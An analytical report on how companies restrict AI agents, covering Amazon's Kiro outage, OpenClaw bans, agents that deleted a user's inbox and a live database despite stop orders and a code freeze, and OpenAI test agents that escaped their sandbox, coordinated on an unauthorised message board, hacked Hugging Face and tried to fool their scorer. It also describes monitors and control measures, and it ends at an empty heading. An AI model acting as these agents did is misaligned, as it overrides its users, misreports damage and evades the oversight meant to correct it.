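A company could run the test itself. It would randomly assign employees who do similar work to two groups, and give both the same model, product, training and budget. One group's assistant could only chat, while the other group's could run code and read company files inside a sandbox. After two months, everyone would predict how often an agent with full access would succeed at a fixed list of tasks, and the company would then run the agent on those tasks to find out. These invented results show how it would compare them:

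| | Chat only | Code and files |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 35% | 65% |
| Actual success with full access | 60% | 60% |
| Error | 25 points too low | 5 points too high |

Random assignment would roughly balance habits, jobs and software between the groups, so the 30-point difference in predictions would come from what the company allowed. Both groups must predict the success of the same unrestricted agent, because if employees rated only the tool they had, a low score from the chat-only group might accurately describe that tool. With about 100 people in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, assuming individual predictions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

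Anthropic's staggered rollout of auto mode offered an easier but rougher comparison. If a survey had found that predictions rose by 12 points among Team users and 4 points among Enterprise users during the weeks when only Team had the new default, the extra 8 points might have come from the looser setting, though other differences between the groups could have contributed. The comparison would also have covered only approval prompts, which are a much smaller restriction than having no agent at all. A company that introduces agents one department at a time could still survey its departments and compare the predictions of those that have agents with those still waiting.

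## Amazon's Kiro outage: an accident with an approved agent

Amazon gives its software engineers AI tools that are much more powerful than a text-only assistant, which can't delete a live system. One of these tools is Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon developed and, according to Gizmodo, steers its engineers toward over rivals such as Claude Code. In December 2025, while engineers were using Kiro, an outage hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power and storage to other companies. The outage was small, but Amazon and the Financial Times explained it differently, and their explanations suggest different rules for agents.

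### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. According to the AI news site The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", the running software and settings that a service depends on. A system used by customers then went down for 13 hours.

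The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Amazon says the tool failed in only one of its 39 geographic regions, and the outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Computing, storage and databases kept working, so a customer there would have lost access to its spending charts but not its website. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which it calls "brief" without giving a duration.

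Published accounts don't specify what the engineers asked Kiro to do. Cloud engineers often delete an environment and rebuild it from a written description, which can be the quickest way to repair a test copy. On a live system, though, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell whether Kiro went beyond its task, mistook a live environment for a test copy, or did roughly what the engineers wanted.

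Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". The employees are anonymous and Amazon has a reputation to protect, so the number of outages is uncertain.

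### Bad access or bad judgment

Amazon blames the outage on a misconfigured role that granted too many permissions. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", saying the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an agent made this one.

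If the role was the problem, Amazon should find and narrow similar roles for both people and software, and can leave its agents as autonomous as before. If the agent's judgment was the problem, narrower roles aren't enough, because some repairs require permission to delete things. Amazon would then need to keep agents away from those repairs, have a person approve each deletion, or improve the agent. The company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits its own diagnosis. The technology news site The Stack questioned whether this requirement covered access by agents.

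The outage required both an agent that chose to delete the environment and a role that allowed it to. In an invented example, a company makes 10,000 repairs to live systems a year. An engineer tries to delete the whole environment in 1 out of 10,000 repairs, and an agent does so in 1 out of 1,000. An attempt causes an outage only if the role allows deletion.

| Share of roles that allow deletion | Outages a year, engineers doing the repairs | Outages a year, agents doing the repairs |
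|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

As Amazon says, a person could cause the same outage here, but handing the repairs to agents makes it ten times as frequent. Narrowing the roles would cut the agents' outages from 2 a year to 0.2, and so would making the agents as careful as the engineers. Doing both would cut them to 0.02. The company can start on the cheaper remedy without deciding which cause was the "real" one.

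Amazon hasn't published the rates that would show how its agents compare with its engineers, but Eric Brandwine, one of its security executives, has described a similar failure. According to *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026), he told The Register that an agent asked to upgrade a database may become fixated on deleting and recreating it. He said that explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding it. This remedy addresses the agent's judgment, so at least some people at Amazon don't treat these failures purely as a matter of access.

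### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the dispute spread to Amazon's shopping website. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four high-severity incidents hit the site in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that had begun months earlier. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

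Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice matters for permissions, although Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked it. If the engineer made the change, tighter limits on the tool's actions wouldn't have prevented the outage, because the tool only had to read a document and answer a question.

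The Financial Times initially reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon says that it introduced no such requirement and that the newspaper has corrected some of its claims.

Several outlets reported a broader measure, based on internal documents. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says that a temporary reset applied to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, called this "controlled friction" and acknowledged that safeguards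 for generative AI weren't fully established.

Amazon's denial and the reports of a reset may both be accurate, because the company could require more review of every change to its most important systems without having a special rule for AI. Requiring review of every change would also be easier to enforce than a rule for AI-assisted changes. Amazon knows which system an engineer is changing, but it may not know whether AI helped write the change, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention it.

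If the 90-day reset began in mid-March, it was due to end in mid-June. No one seems to have publicly reported whether Amazon ended it on time, extended it or made parts of it permanent. Amazon gave no end date for the peer review at AWS.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what the extra reviews cost either. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, if engineers changed each of the 335 systems 20 times a week, and each extra review took half an hour at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $335,000 a week, or about $4.3 million over 90 days. If an hour of failed checkouts cost $5 million, the reset would pay for itself by preventing one such hour. This estimate leaves out the cost of delay, which could be larger. A second review can also prolong an outage if it holds up the repair.

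Amazon would have trouble measuring the reset's true downside. Its engineering leaders wrote in a memo to engineers that long-term outcomes can be delayed, difficult to measure and hard to separate from other trends, and they considered substitutes, such as counting code changes or AI use, deeply flawed (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Some teams still work fast. One at AWS took a new open-source AI model from concept to release in less than a week, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. But that team wasn't changing the checkout system, so its speed is weak evidence about the reset's effects.

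### How an approved agent gets too much access

A company's written policy may be stricter than what its employees' logins permit. For example, the policy might require two approvals for any change to a live system, while an engineer's login allows changes without those approvals in case of emergency. Engineers mostly follow the policy because they know it and could lose their jobs for breaking it. An agent working under the same login can do anything the login permits, and its instructions may not mention the policy.

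An agent can inherit a login without anyone deciding that it should. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details about the company's AWS systems, and the engineer was already signed in, so the agent used the engineer's credentials. The story promotes a product from the security company HYPR, but it is easy to believe because coding agents such as Claude Code can run any command their user can.

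Exceptions for senior staff spread to their agents in the same way. Suppose a company lets ten engineers change live systems without review so that they can repair outages at night. If each engineer runs five agents under their own login, 50 agents have an exception that the security office meant for ten people. The sign-off rule that the Financial Times reported would have had a similar gap. It covered junior and mid-level engineers, so a senior engineer could have let an agent make changes without a colleague's approval.

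Approval also works poorly when it comes from the person who set the task. An engineer who wrongly believes an environment is a test copy will see nothing wrong with a request to delete it. A colleague may notice the mistake if they check which environment it is, but will repeat it if they rely on the engineer's description. Peer review therefore helps most when the reviewer can see what an action will affect. Approval fatigue, which Brandwine also warns about, can weaken peer review too.

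Amazon's alternative is to give every agent its own identity, according to Brandwine. Amazon's logs then show that an agent acted on an engineer's behalf, and the engineer remains responsible for the result. An administrator can also give the agent less access than the engineer has, such as permission to read a live system and propose changes but not to delete anything. If the administrator copies the engineer's permissions instead, the separate identity improves only the logs. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in arguing against human approval, because it sells services for running agents in large numbers.

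*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how one of those services addresses excess access. Greenlight, which Amazon has released as a preview, blocks an agent from all tools and network destinations until the company allows them. An AI model drafts rules from the company's procedures and records. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to look for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Once the company approves the rules, software that the agent can't change checks each tool call against them.

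A check like this might have found the overly broad role before Kiro used it, but it can only compare an agent's access with the rules people have approved. If those rules let the agent delete live environments, Greenlight will allow the deletion. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use the service, but it is too new to know whether it reduces accidents.

### The theft from Binance

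Excess access is more dangerous when an attacker is looking for it. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company says the thieves spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and its internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that these methods helped the thieves reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. An AI tool that can't move money is still dangerous if it can reach people whose access leads to the money. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected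 to the affected engineers.

How much the AI mattered is unclear. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says that the company's own AI tools became part of the attack, which exposed the risks of poor security for workplace AI. Binance's account lists those tools alongside the fake interviews and the tampered developer tool. The thieves had been inside long enough that they might have found another route without the AI, so the whole $6.34 billion shouldn't be counted as a loss caused by AI. But if the AI tools raised the thieves' chance of success even modestly, from 50% to 60%, they added $634 million to Binance's expected loss.

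Binance says it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. The company may still bear most of the loss, because replenishing assets doesn't mean recovering them.

Some precautions against accidents do little against attackers. For example, an attacker who controls an engineer's computer may receive its permission prompts. Narrow access helps with both risks, because it limits what a mistaken agent can delete and what a hijacked one can reach. Other things being equal, a company that gives its agents twice as much work can expect about twice as many accidents. Attackers, however, choose companies partly by how much there is to steal, so an exchange that holds billions of dollars may be an attractive target even if it rarely uses agents.

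### How large and how frequent the losses are

The damage an AI tool can do appears to depend more on what it can access than on how independently it works. Kiro reportedly deleted an entire environment, but the damage was limited because the service only displayed customers' spending. The same action on a payment system could have been extremely expensive. At Binance, people directed the attack and AI tools were only one part of it, yet the loss was enormous. A company's approved AI tools can therefore contribute to losses ranging from trivial to billions of dollars. These cases don't show what a typical loss is, because newspapers are more likely to report accidents at famous companies and very large thefts.

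They also don't show how often approved agents cause harm. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Kiro outage, but it collects reported accidents and doesn't count the times an agent repaired a live system without causing one. One outage would be a poor record for Amazon's agents if they had done 1,000 such repairs, but an excellent one if they had done ten million. Even with a count, the true rate would be very uncertain, because one outage in 100,000 repairs is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 4 million.

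The March outages show why a comparison with ordinary work is also necessary. The two sides' figures together suggest that one of four incidents involved AI. If so, and if engineers used AI for 80% of their changes that week, those changes were about one twelfth as likely to cause an incident as the others. If they used it for only 5%, those changes were about six times as likely to cause one. Amazon hasn't published the percentage, and even if it did, four incidents would be too few to support either conclusion.

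## OpenClaw and Replit: company bans, and accidents among individuals and small firms

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and direct by text message. It spread first among individuals, unlike Kiro, which Amazon chose for its engineers, and several companies banned it within weeks. One argument against such bans is that employees use the agent anyway, on personal computers, where the employer can't see or limit what it does.

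### What OpenClaw can reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It connects a language model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, to a user's files and accounts. A user might ask it over WhatsApp to postpone a meeting, and it would change the calendar and email the other participants. According to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026), it can also organise files, run commands and control the mouse and keyboard. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative, based on the information it has about the user's life and wishes.

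Users choose which accounts to connect to OpenClaw. According to its documentation, the agent's tools run directly on the user's computer in the main session unless the user sets up a sandbox. Without a sandbox, the agent can do much of what the user can do on that computer. Ben Seri of Zafran Security told Fortune (2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules". An OpenClaw agent that reads incoming email, opens private files and sends messages breaks the "rule of two" that insurers may ask about.

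A post on the technology forum Hacker News drew attention to OpenClaw in late January 2026, according to *Agents Unleashed*. The project collected more than 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 196,000 by mid-February. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use, but some people were buying computers to run it. Apple's Mac mini, a small desktop computer that many considered ideal for running OpenClaw, sold out at major Korean online shops, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You*.

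OpenClaw appealed to users because it let them do more with existing models. The security firm Snyk, quoted by Krebs on Security, described developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, and engineers whose agents fixed failing tests while they were away from their desks. These stories fit the idea of a deployment overhang, because the same models did more once individuals gave them more access. But they are testimonials, and people whose agents accomplished nothing had less reason to write about it.

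### The bans and their reasons

Jason Grad, chief executive of Massive, a 20-employee company that provides internet proxy tools, banned OpenClaw from company hardware and work-linked accounts on 26 January, before any employee had installed it. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report in which Grad calls the software "unvetted and high-risk" and describes the company's policy as "mitigate first, investigate second".

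Three days later, an employee of the software company Valere mentioned OpenClaw on an internal channel for new technology, and the company's president quickly banned it. Guy Pistone, Valere's chief executive, told Wired that an agent on a developer's computer could get into the company's cloud services and its clients' credit card details and code. He also worried that the agent was good at cleaning up traces of some of its actions.

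In South Korea, the internet companies Naver and Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun told employees in early February that they were restricting OpenClaw. Kakao said it was restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect the company's "information assets", Seo reports. In March, China's government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

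Meta's position is less clear than many accounts suggest. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned the agent, but Wired's evidence was one anonymous executive, who considered the agent unpredictable and a threat to privacy and had warned his staff that they could be fired for running it on their usual work computers. In Wallstreetcn's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*, Nat Friedman, who leads products at Meta's superintelligence lab, says he bought the lab's team hundreds of Mac minis after using OpenClaw in January. Both accounts could be true if Meta let staff run the agent on computers other than their main ones.

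A week after Valere's ban, Pistone also let the research team run OpenClaw on a separate machine, an employee's old computer, to look for flaws. The team recommended limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel, but concluded that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone gave a team 60 days to make the agent safe for business and said Valere would otherwise give it up. The security company Sophos similarly recommended running OpenClaw in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data.

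Running an agent on an old computer protects the files on an employee's main one, but not the accounts the agent logs in to. If the agent deletes an email on the old computer, it disappears from the employee's mailbox too.

### OpenClaw in companies by late 2026

The project released OpenClaw 2.0 at the end of August, when public interest in OpenClaw had fallen well below its March peak. It added role-based permissions, stronger sandboxing, approval controls and audit records. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, judged that OpenClaw could increasingly address companies' concerns about security and isolation, but "not necessarily by default".

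In September, Lin (2026), writing for the project in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, said that IT departments in most organisations still banned such agents by default. This is an informed impression based on feedback from organisations rather than a measurement, and Lin was announcing a version with stricter controls meant to solve the problem. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described the agent as very useful but a major security challenge.

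OpenAI, where Steinberger has worked since February, is one exception. OpenAI and the software company Red Hat are testing the enterprise version, and Lin says OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its code. One OpenAI engineer describes an agent that can trace a fault, write a fix and merge it into the product. But the example OpenAI gives other companies lets a coding agent propose a fix, not merge it.

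Kakao has also connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its developer platform, so that users can link the agent to Kakao's calendar, maps and other services, DigitalToday reports. The connection uses a login token that expires after ten minutes. A company can reasonably offer its customers an agent that it bars from its own network, because its trade secrets aren't on the customers' computers.

### The deleted inbox

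Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. She had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested which emails to delete or archive. In February 2026 she started using it on her real inbox, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent ran on a Mac mini and could move email to the trash. Only Yue's instruction to wait prevented it from doing so. The real inbox was so large that the conversation filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. OpenClaw then replaced the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, and Yue says the summary left out the instruction.

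A screenshot described by Willison shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

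The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It is unclear from Yue's posts and the press coverage how many were permanently lost. The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so most of the emails were probably recoverable.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. The problem could not have appeared there, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She had even removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

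Within days, OpenClaw released version 2026.2.24, which treats more phrases as orders to stop. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that", which closely match two of Yue's messages, so her accident probably prompted the change. With this version, the agent would probably have stopped at 6:01. But someone still has to be watching, and a phrase only counts if it stands alone, so "Stop don't do anything" might not have worked.

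The agent wrote an apology and recorded a rule requiring it to present a plan and get approval before acting. The rule is another written instruction, so it has the same weakness as the one that compaction removed. A login that could read email but not delete it would have prevented the accident and still let the agent make suggestions.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin spent 12 days building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes an app from the user's descriptions and can also run it and manage its database. Lemkin is a well-known investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and a community for software founders. Replit markets its agent to people like him, who don't program professionally.

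Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It later wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty query results, but a model's account of its own motives is poor evidence of why it chose a command.

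The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Replit let the agent alter a database that served both development and the live app, so a command meant for test data could destroy real records. A professional team would normally use separate databases, but many of Replit's customers wouldn't know to ask for them.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The lasting loss was small, mostly time and confidence in the product, but a user who believed the agent could have given up on recoverable data.

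Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separate databases are a much stronger remedy than OpenClaw's new stop phrases, because they protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

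### Does company caution move accidents elsewhere?

Neither accident shows the effect of a company ban. Lemkin ran his own firm and chose the tool himself. Yue's employer may have had no general ban, and it isn't known whether the Mac mini was hers or one of those Friedman bought. The two cases show that people who set their own permissions, including a professional AI safety researcher, can have serious accidents.

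The argument that bans move accidents elsewhere is based on the claim that employees who can't use an agent at work will use it on their own devices. Surveys of unapproved AI use make this plausible. In 2024, Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. The same year, the software company Software AG surveyed 6,000 office workers, and 46% said they would keep using their AI tools even if their employer banned them. Both sponsors sell software to employers, and Microsoft sells the most obvious approved alternative to unapproved tools.

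The surveys were mostly about chatbots, which need only a browser tab. To run OpenClaw, an employee has to install it, connect accounts and keep a computer switched on, so fewer people are likely to persist after a ban. Survey respondents also risk nothing by saying they would defy an employer, while the Meta executive's team risked their jobs. The 78% who bring their own tools may include people whose companies have no policy or offer no tools, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of bans.

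The argument also depends on personal devices holding work credentials. This is plausible for email, calendars and chat, which many people check on their own phones and laptops. Grad evidently thought so, because Massive's ban included work-linked accounts. Kakao's notice, as reported, covered the internal network and work devices, which would leave a gap if an employee connected a work account to an agent at home. Credentials that would let an agent do the most damage, such as deleting a customer database, are probably less common on personal devices, because many companies allow changes to live systems only from computers they manage.

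A 2025 study for IBM, which sells security software, covered 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches and found that one in five had a breach involving unapproved AI. Unapproved use therefore sometimes reaches company data. But the sample included only organisations with breaches, and the study didn't establish how many of them had banned any AI tools.

The argument also assumes that nobody monitors agents on personal devices. An employer usually can't see what an agent does on a home computer, so it may not know which passwords to change after an accident. But Yue noticed the deletions within minutes because they were happening in her own inbox. Approved agents aren't necessarily closely monitored either, since only about half of the managers in the survey Zorz describes could audit everything their agents did. Personal agents do get less monitoring, but the difference is probably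 smaller than the argument requires.

### When a ban reduces losses

Even if every step is partly right, a ban can do more good than harm. Suppose 300 employees would run OpenClaw on work computers if the company allowed it. Each has a 2% chance of an accident per year, and the average accident costs $50,000. If the company bans it, some of them will run it on their own devices instead, where accidents are more likely because nobody has set up a sandbox.

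| | No ban | Ban, few continue | Ban, many continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the agent | 300 | 60 | 150 |
| Chance of an accident per person | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Accidents a year | 6 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Average loss | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $300,000 | $60,000 | $450,000 |

The ban cuts losses by 80% in one case and raises them by half in the other, though in both cases all the accidents happen out of the company's sight. Knowing where accidents happen is therefore not enough to tell whether a ban reduced losses. The change in losses is the product of three ratios: the share of people who keep using the banned agent, how often they have accidents compared with before, and the size of each loss compared with before. No published survey seems to measure all three for the same company.

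The size of the possible loss may matter most. Pistone feared that an agent on a developer's computer would reach clients' card details and code. A ban that keeps the agent off that computer removes the largest possible losses, even if half the staff use it at home to manage their email. The ban helps much less if developers keep using the agent at home and copy their cloud passwords to that machine.

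The comparison also changes if the company has a third option. *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (Sergey, 2026) argues that companies need a security strategy for such agents, not just a block. Sergey's employer, Adversa AI, is a security vendor and benefits if companies agree, but the argument has some force because an approved agent in a sandbox gives employees less reason to use their own. For Massive, which had 20 employees, a quick ban in January was probably the cheapest way to avoid a large loss, since nobody had vetted OpenClaw. A company that still has only a ban in December is in a weaker position, because its staff have had most of a year to find ways around it.

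### Why incident counts can't settle it

A tally of known accidents would be an unreliable guide to whether they happen mostly to individuals or to companies, because accounts of the same accident can conflict. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that the agent in Yue's accident "tried to delete" the emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that it deleted hundreds. The AI Incident Database record rests on a single press report and dates from June, almost four months after the event. Accounts of the Replit case also differ, with Windows Central describing the loss of a company's code base and Lemkin reporting the loss of a database.

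The OECD's monitor also collects hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. One entry is *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), so a count of OpenClaw entries would rise when companies ban the agent. Someone using that count to compare cautious and permissive companies could mistake bans for accidents.

Publicity also distorts the numbers. Yue posted about her accident herself, and the post spread because she was a safety researcher who had lost control of an agent. Lemkin was documenting his project in public when Replit's agent deleted his database. A company may keep a similar accident quiet to avoid worrying customers or inviting lawsuits. Amazon's outage became public only after employees spoke anonymously to a newspaper. Most accidents among individuals, such as the loss of a folder of old photographs, don't make the news either.

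In an invented example, a database lists 20 accidents among individuals and 5 at companies. If individuals publicise one accident in 50 and companies one in 500, the true totals are 1,000 and 2,500, so companies have had more. But if companies also gave agents ten times as much work, their accident rate was only a quarter of the individuals' rate. Which group looks worse therefore depends on what share of its accidents each publicises and how much work it gives agents, and nobody knows either for OpenClaw. It is free software that runs on its users' own computers, so no company has a complete record of how much they use it.

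Insurers may eventually have better figures for companies, since a firm has to report a loss to claim for it. They would also need to record whether the company had approved the agent and whose device it ran on. Their data would still leave out uninsured firms and most individuals, the groups to which accidents have supposedly shifted.

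## OpenAI: research slowed after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had detailed logs of the accident, whereas OpenClaw's users have no shared record of OpenClaw's accidents. OpenAI responded by restricting agents across its research and delaying some of its most important training. The case therefore offers a rare chance to estimate how much caution slows an AI lab's research.

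The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. They obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and code, and agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and made its role public on 21 July.

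### Safeguards that only customers had

OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, which a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden. But the tests also lacked other protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the system prompt (standing instructions on how to behave), the harness (the software that gives the model its instructions and runs its tool calls) and the auto-review model that checks risky actions.

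OpenAI also had AI monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of trouble. They covered many large training runs and most use of coding agents by staff, but not these tests. A monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't reduce what an agent can do, so OpenAI could have used one and still got its measurement.

After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. It found that the customers' harness and system prompt can reduce these attempts more than 100-fold. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and says they used the Codex setup, but in its summary it names ChatGPT's. Neither document gives the number of trials or the rates behind the ratio, so it is hard to tell how precise the figure is.

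Even a 100-fold reduction leaves some risk when there are enough agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 1 in 20 of 20,000 agents tried to break out, there would be 1,000 attempts, which the customers' setup would reduce to about ten. Ten agents could have helped each other far less than 1,000 could, but one agent was enough to start the main message board.

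The deleted inbox and database suggested that technical limits are more reliable than instructions. Here the technical limit failed because the agents found unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox let them reach. Better instructions might have prevented most of the attempts. OpenAI ran its auto-review model on records of the attack and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. An agent this good at finding flaws may need technical limits, clear instructions and automated review together.

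### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

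On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed that service. Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and tightened its access rules. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Without that knowledge, the trouble could look like a fixable flaw in one piece of software. Other staff had seen what the agents were doing, but the process for deciding who should act on it had failed. OpenAI is still reviewing why those observations didn't reach the leaders.

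### What OpenAI paused

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access for the sandboxes in which research models run code. It also paused frontier-model inference (running a model rather than training it) in its research clusters wherever the model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. By the end of July, OpenAI had also shut down the internal research model that led the attack, along with related models.

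OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training rewards its successful attempts. Many of those tasks involve tools, so a training run can contain many agents with the same opportunities to misbehave as agents in a test. The company delayed its largest planned run for longer while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

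Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Other research and product work continued. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the paused inference came from agents helping its staff with research, rather than from models being trained or tested. Its accounts therefore show that caution slowed research on agents, but they don't show how much it slowed the agents' own work on research.

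Several of the restrictions are permanent. Code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox, and OpenAI has separated higher-risk work from the internet with multiple layers of controls. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

The monitors include simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system finds a concern. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

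On 27 June, the run continued after an alarm because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Under the new rule, if that alarm had counted as severe, staff would have had to pause the run two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The rule still depends on people responding, but OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

Under the rule, false alarms could waste a lot of training time. If they stopped a training run for six hours a week, the run would lose 3.6% of its time. Over a year, that is nearly as much as a two-week pause. OpenAI hasn't published how often staff have had to pause anything.

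### Estimating the cost

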